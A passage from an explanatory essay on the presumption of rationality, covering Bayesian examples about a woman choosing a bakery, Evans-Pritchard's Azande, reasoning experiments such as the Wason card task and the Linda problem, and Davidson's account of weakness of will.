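- *Random, and goes far:* 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- *Chance that she is rational:* 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.025) ≈ 20%

A single walk has reduced his confidence from 95% to 20%. If he sees a second one, it falls to about 0.3%.

If her preference is a coin toss to him, a rational Ana has about a 37% chance of going far, which is the average of 73% and 0.7%. This is not much lower than the 50% for a random Ana. The first product becomes 0.95 × 0.37 ≈ 0.35, and his confidence falls only to about 93%. The table gives the result for other degrees of knowledge:

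| Confidence beforehand that she prefers white | Confidence that she is rational, after seeing her go far |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 99% | 35% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 0% | 97% |

An observer who has even a little doubt about her tastes can keep the presumption. If he is 90% sure that she prefers white bread, and she takes a walk that would be foolish for someone with that preference, he will still think she is probably rational and will mostly change his mind about which bread she prefers. In the coin-toss case, his confidence that she prefers rye rises from 50% to about 96%, while his confidence in her rationality barely changes. Popper's policy of blaming the model leads to the same conclusion in cases like this, because the observer was much less sure of her goal than of her rationality.

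Watching for longer helps only if he limits how often her goals can change. Suppose he starts from the coin toss and, over ten Saturdays, sees her go to each bakery five times. If her preference stays the same throughout and each choice is otherwise independent, his confidence that she is rational falls to about 74%. If he allows that she may form a new preference each Saturday, with the same even odds, it stays at about 93%, hardly lower than after one choice, even though a coin would have split her choices in much the same way.

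These numbers depend on random choice being the only alternative. If the observer also considered that she might cross the park out of habit, a regular series of long walks would count in favour of habit too. He would then have to find out whether she prefers rye or is merely used to the route, for example by seeing where she goes when the near bakery also has rye.

### One walk, one domain or the whole agent

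When evidence defeats the presumption, the interpreter still has to decide how much of Ana's behaviour that evidence affects. If she forgot the white loaf because she was thinking about a letter, he should withdraw the presumption only for that walk. He has no reason to think she also paid the wrong price or misread the letter.

Sometimes a person's failures of rationality are concentrated in one kind of decision. Suppose Ana always wants to get home quickly, but keeps choosing the longer of two routes after comparing them on a map, and cannot say why. She plans her time well at work and manages her money sensibly. The interpreter should stop presuming that she is rational about routes, and explain her detours by whatever goes wrong when she reads maps. To do this, he needs to have seen several failures of the same sort and to know that she wanted to arrive quickly each time. He can often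 learn what she wanted from her other behaviour, such as her complaints about being late.

Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a mind might contain a module (a part specialised for one kind of task) that is irrational enough to challenge the principle of charity. A defender of the principle could reply that nothing in such a module counts as a belief. But if we can predict what the person does better by assigning beliefs to the module than by describing it in any other way, this reply looks like a decision about how to use the word "belief".

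The presumption is much harder to rebut for the whole agent. If nothing she said or did made sense, we could not show that any of it failed to serve her goals, since we would not know what they were. An undercutting defeater does not require us to know her goals. If a doctor finds that Ana is delirious with a high fever, we should stop presuming that she is rational in anything she does until the delirium passes. So when we withdraw the presumption for a whole agent, it is usually because we have learned something about her condition or because, as Davidson imagined, every attempt to interpret her has failed.

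The law sometimes sets a different presumption for a whole class of people. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey 2025) gives the example of the presumption that a child had no criminal intention. A prosecutor therefore has to establish an intention that the court might readily infer if the defendant were an adult. An interpreter can likewise be cautious about presuming that toddlers or patients coming round from an anaesthetic are rational, without waiting for each of them to make a mistake.

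### Witchcraft among the Azande

Anthropologists have had to decide whether to withdraw the presumption for a whole domain of belief shared by many people. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande, a central African people, believed that witches carry a physical substance in their intestines. They thought that a post-mortem could prove someone a witch by finding this substance, and that it passes down the male line. Since a Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, it seems to follow that if one man is a witch, his whole clan are witches. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande "see the sense of this argument" but do not accept its conclusion, which would make their whole notion of witchcraft contradictory. He explained that they had no theoretical interest in the subject, and that the situations in which they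 talked about it did not force them to confront the problem.

The philosopher Peter Winch objected that Evans-Pritchard had misunderstood the Azande. In Winch's view, Zande ideas about witchcraft are not meant to explain the world as a scientific theory does. He thought that a European who presses these ideas towards a contradiction, where Zande thought would not naturally go, is making a category mistake. He also thought that standards of rationality differ between societies, so we should judge Zande beliefs by standards found in Zande life.

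The sociologist Steven Lukes placed Winch's answer among five that anthropologists and philosophers had given when magical or religious beliefs seemed irrational. They have different consequences for the presumption of rationality:

| Answer | Defenders | What happens to the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| The beliefs are symbolic, and we should no more test them for truth than we would a sonnet | Edmund Leach, Raymond Firth, John Beattie | It has little to do, because people are not trying to describe how things are |
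| The beliefs are incomprehensible to us | Elsdon Best, writing about the Maori | It fails for a people's whole way of thinking |
| The beliefs are attempts at explanation, reached by sensible methods but mostly mistaken | Edward Tylor, James Frazer and, more sympathetically, Robin Horton | It survives, since a false belief need not be irrational |
| The beliefs are "mystical" and "prelogical", though they form a coherent system of their own | Lucien Lévy-Bruhl | It fails by our standards in one domain, while practical life goes on much as ours does |
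| The beliefs are rational by the standards of their own culture | Winch | It survives because the standards change |

Lukes argued that some standards cannot vary in this way. If a people did not distinguish truth from falsity, or could not see that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, we could not learn their language and would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs at all. Best's claim therefore undermines itself, since he credited the Maori with thoughts he said we could never understand. Other standards do depend on context, such as what counts as a good reason for calling someone a witch. Lukes concluded that we need both kinds of standard to understand a belief, and that a people who accept the laws of logic in general may still hold particular beliefs that violate them.

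His position fits the Zande case better than Winch's. If Evans-Pritchard is right that the Azande see the sense of the argument, they recognise the inference themselves, without a European supplying it, and stop short of the conclusion. Winch may well be right that they do not intend a scientific theory, but people without a theory can still contradict themselves. The contradiction could also matter in practice. If a man's accusers cite his father's post-mortem, he might reasonably ask why they don't accuse his uncles as well.

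Winch's advice works better where there is independent evidence for the charitable reading. Evans-Pritchard also worked among the Nuer, who say that a twin is a bird. Lévy-Bruhl had taken statements of this sort as signs of a prelogical mind, but Evans-Pritchard found that the Nuer associate both twins and birds with Spirit, call twins "people of the above", and regard a twin birth as a special revelation. He read the sentence as expressing a twin's relation to God, which fits other things the Nuer say. The interpreter therefore has evidence that they don't mean "is a bird" in its usual sense, and doesn't have to assume it just to avoid attributing an absurdity to them.

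### Henderson's two stages

David Henderson argues that whether an interpreter may conclude that people really are contradicting themselves depends on how far the interpretation has progressed. In *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability*, Toadvine sets out Henderson's account, which has two main stages.

In the first stage, the interpreter builds a rough translation and must rely on charity, much as Davidson's radical interpreter does. If his translation makes people say something wildly irrational, he should suspect the translation. But even at this stage, he can expect some mistakes where psychologists have found that people often make them.

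In the second stage, the translation works well enough for the interpreter to identify particular errors and investigate them. He now replaces the principle of charity with what Henderson calls the principle of explicability, attributing the beliefs and practices he can best explain, whether or not they are rational. Unexpectedly good reasoning needs an explanation too. If someone who has never studied mathematics seems to produce a difficult proof in conversation, the interpreter should be as puzzled as by an elementary blunder.

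Henderson's second stage resembles Thagard and Nisbett's level 3 but is more lenient about errors that nobody can yet explain. The interpreter may attribute an error of a kind that people are known to make and look for its cause later. This resolves the difficulty that the cashier's wrong total posed for level 3. Even a surprising error need not make him change the translation immediately. He should go back to his early assumptions only if he still cannot explain the error when the rest of the interpretation is well developed.

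Explaining an error takes more than a generalisation about who makes it. Toadvine's example is a group of believers who go on asserting that God is omnipotent while admitting that the idea is paradoxical. An interpreter who has met several such believers can expect the next one to do the same. To explain why, he also needs a psychological or sociological account, for example of how people hold on to religious convictions.

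Evans-Pritchard seems to have been in Henderson's second stage. He understood Zande well enough to follow accusations, post-mortems and talk of descent, so he could not easily remove the contradiction by translating "clan" or "witch" differently. He also had an explanation, which was that the Azande dealt with witchcraft one case at a time and had no occasion to work out what followed for whole clans. People often end up with inconsistent beliefs this way, and it doesn't require a special Zande logic. He was therefore justified in attributing some inconsistency to them. He would not have been justified if he had been there only a week, known forty words of the language and heard someone say that a witch's brother was not a witch.

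His conclusion was still open to revision. An interpreter could ask whether the Azande distinguish between inheriting the substance and using it to harm people. If they think that most people who inherit it never use it, they may call only the active ones witches, which would remove much of the contradiction. The interpreter could also check when the Azande accept arguments from descent. If they accepted every such argument that cleared a relative of suspicion but rejected every one that implicated a relative, the interpreter would have evidence of a bias in their reasoning, and would need to explain that bias rather than a lack of interest in theory.

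### The possibility of a hidden reason

Someone might object that an interpreter should never stop looking. Further study of the Azande might always reveal a distinction that Evans-Pritchard missed, and Ana might have had a reason for crossing the park that she has told nobody. The objection has some force, because historians and anthropologists have often found sense in what their predecessors thought absurd.

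Further study could reveal a hidden mistake as well as a hidden reason. Ana may have bought rye every Saturday for years because she once misread a sign and has never checked. If the mere possibility of new evidence stopped us from calling her action irrational, it should also stop us from calling it rational. The objection seems stronger against a verdict of irrationality only because the presumption lets us assume rationality without proof. Once enough evidence has defeated the presumption in a particular case, someone who still believes in a hidden reason has to produce evidence for it.

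The bakery calculation can include the possibility of a hidden reason. Suppose the observer knows that Ana prefers white bread, but allows a 1% chance that an unknown errand made the far bakery as attractive to her as it would be to someone who prefers rye. As in the second row of the table above, after seeing her go far he should be 35% confident that she acted rationally, rather than 20%. He then asks her, looks in her bag and talks to the shopkeepers. If this search would uncover an errand nine times in ten when there was one, and it uncovers nothing, his confidence falls to about 22%. The search has made a hidden reason less likely, which it could not do if he treated every failure to find a reason as a sign that he had to look harder.

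How long an interpreter should look for a mistranslation behind an apparent contradiction depends on how often such searches succeed. An anthropologist in the first month of fieldwork will often find one, so he should keep looking. After two years, when he has used most of the words in question successfully in hundreds of conversations, he will find one much less often. Toadvine considers the worry that a method like Henderson's might confirm itself by fitting every oddity into some explanation. Henderson replies that interpreters who use the method are still left with anomalies, which wouldn't happen if it could explain everything.

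We can restore the presumption after withdrawing it. If the shopkeeper next to the far bakery remembers a week later that Ana collected a parcel on Saturday and asked him to keep quiet about it, we have a new reason to think her walk made sense, and a reason to doubt her story about forgetting the white loaf.

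## Experiments on human reasoning and what they show

Henderson's interpreter may expect mistakes where psychologists have found that people often make them, but psychologists have disagreed about how often people reason badly. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for models of how people draw inferences in many kinds of task. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rejected this conclusion and argued that people rely on a few heuristics, or rules of thumb. Much of the dispute since then has been about a small number of tasks that most people seem to get wrong.

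### The card task

In 1968 Peter Wason showed participants four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides showed D, another letter, 3 and 7. He gave the participants the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and asked which cards they needed to turn over to find out whether the rule was true of these four.

The answer is D and 7. A 7 with a D behind it would break the rule, but the 3 cannot break it, whatever is on its other side. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes a group of 128 university students, only five of whom solved a problem of this kind.

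Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, analysed 228 experiments with three sorts of rule. Abstract rules are like Wason's, and everyday rules concern such things as how people travel to different places. Permission rules say what people may do, for example that beer drinkers must be over 19, and participants look for anyone who might be breaking them. The table translates the choices into Wason's cards:

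| Sort of rule | D alone | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Permission | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who made some other selection, so they overstate how well people do. Ragni and colleagues analyse one experiment in which only about 6% of 351 participants chose the right pair. The good results with permission rules are also hard to compare with the rest, because looking for people who break a rule is a different task from finding out whether a rule is true.

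People who give the common answers choose their evidence badly, which violates epistemic rationality, but they may still be instrumentally rational. Someone who wants to test the rule and turns over the cards she believes will test it is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief.

The mistakes are also far from random. Ragni and colleagues compared the real experiments with simulated ones in which each card was chosen independently, at the same rate as in the real data. The real selections were more predictable, which suggests that people choose the cards as a set. Grüne-Yanoff explains the choice of D alone by saying that people infer "3" from "D" and the rule, but neglect the inference from "not 3" to "not D". This doesn't explain why even more people choose D and 3. Ragni and colleagues favour a theory that does better, on which people without insight into the task begin with the D and, if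 they also read the rule backwards, add the 3. One of them, Philip Johnson-Laird, had devised this theory with Wason in 1970, so an independent test would be welcome.

Some participants stuck to their answer even after seeing why it was wrong. Stich describes a version with partly masked cards, in which people who had asked to see under only one mask were then asked to remove a second. Many agreed that the second card broke the rule but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first. This poses a difficulty for Føllesdal, who expects people to correct a mistake when someone points it out in terms they can understand. He could reply that these participants had not yet understood their mistake, although they had understood enough to see that the rule was false.

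### Linda and the two hospitals

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

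The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet most people ranked it higher. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents made this mistake even when comparing only those two statements. In their own experiments, Charness and colleagues found that small payments for a correct answer lowered the error rate, and that discussing the problem in groups of three lowered it much further.

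Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. They asked 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers third. That ranking is reasonable, because being a feminist does make a bank teller more like Linda. But people who treat this resemblance as probability violate epistemic rationality, because their degrees of belief break a law of probability.

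The hospital problem comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Subjective Probability* (1972). About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. Over a year, which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Kahneman and Tversky later reported the answers of 95 students. Of these, 53 said the two hospitals would have about the same number of such days, and the rest were evenly divided between the large hospital and the small one.

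The small hospital should have about twice as many such days. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and the hospitals have exactly 15 and 45 births a day, a day counts at the small hospital when at least 10 of the babies are boys. That happens on about 15% of days, or 55 days a year. At the large hospital, a day counts when at least 28 are boys, which happens on about 7% of days, or 25 days a year. Most of the students therefore had a false belief about chance, so the failure was again epistemic. *Revisiting representativeness heuristic classic paradigms* (2024) repeated nine problems from the 1972 paper with 623 participants and reproduced the original results for eight.

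### Preference reversals

The three tasks so far concern what people believe. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a result about what people prefer. They offered students pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. A pair that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used in 1979 shows how this works:

- *The safer bet:* a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
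- *The long shot:* an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Suppose a safer bet and a long shot are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value the bets separately. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Grether and Plott suspected that the effect would disappear once people had a financial reason to think carefully, but they found it with real money too.

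These answers violate the economists' requirement that preferences be consistent. Suppose Ana would buy or sell the long shot for $5 and the safer bet for $3.80, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader could sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.80, leaving her $1.20 poorer and with no bet.

A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the chance of losing, but give the chance of winning more weight when they choose. An observer would conclude that Ana likes risk if he asked her only for prices, but that she avoids it if he saw only her choices. This is a more serious problem for explaining actions than the card task, because the observer can no longer assume that she has one preference that either method would reveal.

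### Cohen's argument that experiments cannot show irrationality

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), the Oxford philosopher L. J. Cohen argued that no experiment could show that people are fundamentally irrational. As Stich sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. *We justify norms of reasoning by our intuitions.* These are people's "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that a particular inference is right or wrong.
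2. *A theory of how we ought to reason is the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions.* It can ignore a few exceptions, as the ideal gas laws do.
3. *A psychological theory of people's competence fits the same intuitions in the same way.* Competence here means the underlying ability to judge what follows from what.
4. *So the two theories are the same,* and normal people's competence cannot fall short of the norms.

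Cohen accepts that people make mistakes, but regards them as failures of performance. We say ungrammatical things when we are tired or forget how our sentence began, even though we still know the grammar. Similarly, in his view, the students who chose D and 3 had the competence to choose D and 7, but something interfered.

Stich replies that people may differ in competence. A French speaker and a Korean speaker have different grammars, and we don't ask which of them is right. If people also differ in their underlying principles of reasoning, Cohen's method will produce several sets of norms, and he needs to say which is correct. He could say that each person's principles are right for that person, or that the majority's are right for everyone. Most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Either answer would imply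 that they are right to ignore it, which Stich thinks absurd. In practice, he says, we defer to experts, whose judgment can lead us to distrust our own intuitions.

Thagard and Nisbett also reject the comparison with grammar. Native speakers know their own language almost by definition, but we have no similar reason to assume that everyone can reason well about chance. University students without statistical training differ markedly in how well they do it. Methods of inference have also improved over the last 400 years, while English grammar has not, and we can use the new methods to correct the intuitions we started from.

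Cohen is right to ask where norms come from if not from human judgment. Psychologists who mark the Linda answers as wrong rely on the conjunction rule, and they accept that rule partly because it seems obvious that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Stich's appeal to experts does not resolve the difficulty, since we still need some way to recognise experts and to decide between those who disagree.

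The hospital problem is much harder for Cohen. Most people's untutored answer is wrong, and we could show this by counting the days in the hospitals' records. He could reply that a patient teacher could lead people to the right answer from their intuitions about single coin tosses. That is probably true, but then their competence is an ability to learn the norm, and they may not already reason by it. To explain what an untrained person did, an interpreter needs to know how that person reasons without training.

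### Whether participants answered a different question

A participant who understood the task differently from the experimenter may have given a good answer to the question she thought she was answering. *A Momentary Lapse Of Reason* (Grigoriadou 2009) discusses Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen's version of this view. They distinguish reasoning *to* an interpretation, or working out what the words mean, from reasoning *from* one, and they deny that classical logic is the only standard for the second. If a neighbour tells Ana that the far bakery has rye on Saturdays, she probably won't reject his claim because it has none one Saturday. Someone who similarly takes Wason's rule to allow exceptions has less reason to look for a single card that breaks it.

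Another suggestion is that people read Wason's "if" as "if and only if", which can account for some of the answers but not the two most common ones. On that reading, a D without a 3 or a 3 without a D would break the rule. Any of the four cards could reveal such a pairing, so participants should turn over all four. In the experiment with 351 people, only 19 did so.

In the Linda problem, participants might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a reply based on another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They asked 86 people to rank several statements by probability, including either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" but not both. The feminist bank teller still got the better average rank, 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. No single person contradicted herself, because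 nobody ranked both, but the result is evidence that resemblance affects judgments of probability even without the misleading contrast.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in a task about words, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another 53 the same about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" in sixth place, presumably because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

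Some psychologists think that people give the answer that would be most useful outside the laboratory. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that participants choose the cards they would expect to learn most from if the things on them were as common as things in ordinary life. A doctor who suspects that a rare berry causes a rash would do well to examine people who have eaten the berry and people who have the rash. Asking everyone without a rash whether they have eaten it would take far too long, although one "yes" could refute her theory. By analogy, people who choose D and 3 are following a good strategy for investigating the world. Ragni and colleagues set this theory aside because it predicts only which pairs of cards tend to go together, not how often people will make each selection. Even if the theory is right, the strategy is poorly suited to four cards on a table, since turning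 over the 7 takes almost no effort.

### Rational given limited time and memory

Cognitive scientists still disagree about what to conclude from such errors. Some divide the mind into a fast, intuitive system that often makes mistakes and a slow, deliberate one that corrects some of them. In *50 years of the selection task*, Khemlani (2018) reports one such theory, in which intuition picks cards that match the rule and deliberation picks possible counterexamples. One objection to dividing the mind this way is that rational models work best for vision and the control of movement, which are among the fastest and most automatic things people do. Other researchers would abandon formal standards of rationality in describing thought. A third group, including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, keeps the standards but applies them to a mind with limited time and memory.

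On this third view, an error can be the price of a good shortcut. Suppose Ana wonders whether the far bakery has rye more often than not. In fact it has rye on 70% of Saturdays. She recalls a few past Saturdays at random and goes with the majority. A correct answer is worth 10 to her and a wrong one 0, and each Saturday she recalls costs her some effort. The table gives the average value of recalling different numbers of Saturdays, after subtracting the effort:

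| Saturdays recalled | Chance of a correct answer | Value if each costs 0.3 | Value if each costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 6.70 | 6.90 |
| 3 | 78% | 6.94 | 7.54 |
| 5 | 84% | 6.87 | 7.87 |
| 11 | 92% | 5.92 | 8.12 |

If recalling each memory lowers her payoff by 0.3, she should stop at three, even though she will be wrong more than a fifth of the time. Several researchers have proposed that people estimate probabilities in roughly this way, from small samples, and that this explains some of their systematic errors.

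Someone could also misuse the idea to protect the presumption of rationality, as the table shows. A theorist can set the penalty for remembering at 0.3 if Ana recalls three Saturdays, and at 0.1 if she recalls eleven. Thagard and Nisbett make this complaint about theories of choice. They cite a 1978 survey by James March, who listed seven types of constraint that theorists had used to preserve the assumption that people choose rationally. They argue that assuming such constraints can explain away almost any departure from the standards.

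That people are "rational given limits" is a finding only when researchers measure the limits independently and use them to predict errors they have not yet seen. They might estimate how much effort remembering takes from how long Ana takes to recall each Saturday, then predict how her answers will change if they double the reward. The effect of payment on the Linda problem is mild evidence for this explanation, because people should think harder when a right answer is worth more. The explanation is less plausible for the participants in the card task who had already seen the card that broke the rule, because accepting the correction would have taken little further effort.

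Even a successful account of this kind would not make the answers correct. Ana's shortcut may be the best one available to her and still produce a false belief.

### Whether ordinary people are charitable

Philosophers often write as if everyone presumes that other people are rational. Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, and believed they were the first to do so. In their first study, 232 people recruited online read short dialogues containing weak arguments, such as that a policy must be harmless because no study has found it harmful. Some participants rated how convinced they were by each argument, from 0 to 100. Others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue *should* be.

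The average ratings were almost the same, 46 for oneself and 47 for the other person. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Madsen and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 27 times as probable if the groups differed very little or not at all as they were if the groups differed more. Four other dialogues, about whether to trust a friend, an enemy, a doctor or a musician on a medical product, gave a similar result.

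The second study asked 100 people in the United Kingdom about two politicians, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. Participants rated each politician's expertise and trustworthiness, then judged an economic policy he backed. They did both for themselves and as they thought a staunch supporter of his would. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated Sunak's trustworthiness 0.24 but expected his supporters to rate it 0.76. A single Bayesian model predicted both sets of judgments of his policy fairly well. It predicted 0.47 for participants' own judgments, which were actually 0.51, and 0.72 for the judgments they expected from supporters, which were actually 0.81. Participants seem to have thought that Sunak's supporters started from different beliefs but reasoned from them in much the same way as participants did.

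Madsen and colleagues point out that participants judged arguments on a screen, with little background information and nothing at stake. Another problem is that the first study asked how convinced someone *should* be. Participants could apply the same standard to everybody while expecting most people to fall short of it. The second study avoids this by asking what supporters would think. But neither study shows what people do when someone reaches a conclusion they find absurd, which is when they most need the presumption of rationality.

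The results also fit the principle of humanity at least as well as the principle of charity. Participants found fairly weak arguments moderately convincing and thought that others should too, so they held others to their own standard, even if that standard was mistaken.

Presuming too much rationality can also be unkind. Thagard and Nisbett report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's suggestion that if we think reason never errs, we will attribute other people's harmful actions to self-interest. For example, if an official closes a clinic because he misread the statistics, a local resident who assumes he understood them may conclude that he was corrupt.

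### Explaining an action by a bias

Stich describes an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them false scores, then explained the deception and showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned their scores in advance. People given low scores still rated their ability lower than people given average scores did.

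Suppose one of the low scorers later decides not to volunteer for a telephone helpline because she wants to help people and believes she would be bad at judging how desperate a caller is. This ordinary intentional explanation presumes that she acts rationally on her belief. The bias explains why she still holds the belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. An interpreter who presumed that she had also updated her beliefs properly would have to look for some other reason for her decision, such as laziness, and would probably be wrong.

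Knowing about a bias can also help an observer identify someone's goal. Suppose he is 90% confident that a participant in the card task is trying to test the rule, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she only wants to finish quickly, in which case she will point to the two cards the rule mentions. She chooses D and 3. If he presumes that only 1% of people who try to test the rule would choose those cards, his confidence that she was trying falls to about 8%. If he knows that about 39% of them would, it falls only to 78%. Expecting her to reason too well would have led him to conclude that she wasn't trying.

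The interpreter still needs evidence that the bias applies to the particular case. People who fail with letters and numbers may do well when looking for under-age drinkers, so a mistake in one task is a poor reason to expect a mistake in the other. These experiments also give him little reason to doubt that Ana, who has bought bread every week for years, knows how to get the loaf she wants.

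## Weakness of will, self-deception and delusion

Most people who choose D and 3 in the card task don't know that they are breaking a rule of reasoning. But people also sometimes violate standards that they accept and have in mind at the time. For example, someone might stay up arguing about politics although she thinks she should stop, or believe that she will pass a test although she thinks the evidence points the other way. Such cases raise a special difficulty for explaining what people do and believe by their reasons, which Davidson discussed in several essays.

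Not everything that looks foolish raises the difficulty. Davidson sees no puzzle in explaining why someone tries to climb Everest without oxygen if she has weighed the dangers against her ambitions. He also recalls walking into his neighbour's house in Princeton, a mirror image of his own, and mistaking it for his. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her, and he supposed that his own wife had rearranged the furniture and bought some more. He thinks he was irrational only in departing from his own standards. He normally considers other hypotheses when he has to invent strange explanations, but this time he was slow to do so.

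### The man who went back for the branch

Davidson borrows an example from one of Freud's case histories. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and endangering people. He gets off, returns to the park and puts the branch back where he found it. Except for the stumble, he does everything for a reason, and each of his actions has an ordinary intentional explanation.

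Now suppose he also considers the time and trouble of going back, judges that all things considered he should stay on the tram, and goes back anyway. This is weakness of will, or akrasia. According to *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, Davidson set three conditions for it. The agent acts intentionally, believes he could do something else instead, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

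The man went back to remove a danger. If we give only this reason, his action looks sensible and we have left out what was irrational about it. If we say instead that some force took hold of him, we no longer seem to be explaining something he did. Davidson calls this the underlying paradox of irrationality. When we explain an irrational act too well, we make it secretly rational, but when we attribute incoherence too freely, we lose the background of rationality we need to call anything irrational.

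Some philosophers have avoided the paradox by denying that people ever act this way. According to Plato, Socrates argued that nobody willingly acts against what he knows to be best, so the man must have been ignorant of something. Others compare him to Medea, who begs her own hand not to kill her children, and say that a passion overpowered him and that going back was not his intentional act. Aristotle suggested that a weak-willed person is temporarily unaware of part of what he knows, such as how long the trip will take. Davidson accepts that some cases are like Medea's and others fit Aristotle's description, but he thinks that people also act against their judgment while fully aware of all the considerations.

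*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative and Akrasia* (2014) similarly objects to theories on which we only ever act against what other people think best, or against what we ourselves thought best a little earlier. Sometimes we seem to act against what we think best at that very moment. This appearance is not conclusive. *Akrasia and Irrationality* warns that someone who sincerely says another course would be better may be confused or self-deceived, or may change his mind. But an interpreter can look for further evidence. If the man grumbles all the way to the park that this is absurd, and asks a friend to keep him on the tram next time, he probably hasn't changed his mind.

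Davidson argues that the man is inconsistent only because he also holds that he ought to act on whatever he judges best, everything considered. Davidson calls this the principle of continence. Having reasons both for and against going back is not inconsistent, since nearly every action has both. The man's intention also doesn't contradict his judgment that he should stay on the tram, because that judgment is conditional on certain considerations.

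The man's desire to remove the danger therefore affects what he does in two ways:

1. *It is a reason for going back.* He weighs it against the time and trouble, and finds it the weaker consideration.
2. *It causes him to ignore the principle of continence.* Because he wants so much to go back, he doesn't act on the result of his weighing.

The desire gives the agent a motive for ignoring the principle, but no reason to think the principle is mistaken. His action is therefore irrational, even though he had a reason for it.

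The presumption of rationality is only partly defeated here, and only for one act. We can no longer presume the man did what he judged best, but we still presume he got off the tram because he wanted to reach the park and believed this was the way to get there.

### A divided mind

This solution requires a mental state to cause something for which it is not a reason. If we describe the man's desire simply as an event in his brain, its effect is no more irrational than the effect of a blow to the head. But if we describe it as a desire, we expect it to explain its effects by giving a reason for them.

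Davidson points out that such causes are not puzzling when two people are involved. Suppose a woman grows a beautiful flower to lure her neighbour into her garden. Her desire causes him to want a closer look, but it is not his reason for wanting one, and he may know nothing about it. Davidson suggests that parts of a single mind can affect one another in a similar way. One part of the man's mind contains his judgment that he should stay on the tram, with the beliefs and values that support it. Another contains his intention to go back, with its own supporting reasons. Each part is more consistent than the whole, and a boundary lies wherever one state causes another without being a reason for it.

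Davidson took the idea of a divided mind from Freud but made it much less dramatic. The parts are not little people and need not be permanent. They can share many beliefs, and no part has to be unconscious, so the man may know that he is behaving foolishly, and why.

Davidson calls the boundaries "conceptual aids" and says that we do not discover them by introspection. They let us describe the man without contradicting ourselves, but they do not explain why he gave in to his desire today and resisted it last week.

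Mental causes that are not reasons can also be harmless. In an example from Alfred Mele, reported by Gozzano (1999) in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, someone learns an acronym for the seven hills of Rome. Recalling the acronym causes him to recall the names, but is not a reason for recalling them. Gozzano replies that Davidson needs to claim only that all irrationality involves such causes, not that all such causes are irrational. Davidson thinks something similar happens when people reform themselves. If a smoker decides to rid herself of her desire for cigarettes, her reasons come from her other values and not from the desire she is trying to change. An interpreter who finds a mental cause that is not a reason must therefore still ask whether the agent has departed from her own standards.

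### Heil's objections

Heil (1989), in *Minds Divided*, objected that the divided mind is a needlessly complicated explanation and offered a simpler one, in which the mind need not have parts. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, quotes his example of someone who insults a man called Wayne despite judging that he shouldn't. On Heil's account, the speaker ranks his desire to insult Wayne low when he decides what he has most reason to do, but the desire is stronger than its ranking warrants, so he forms the intention anyway.

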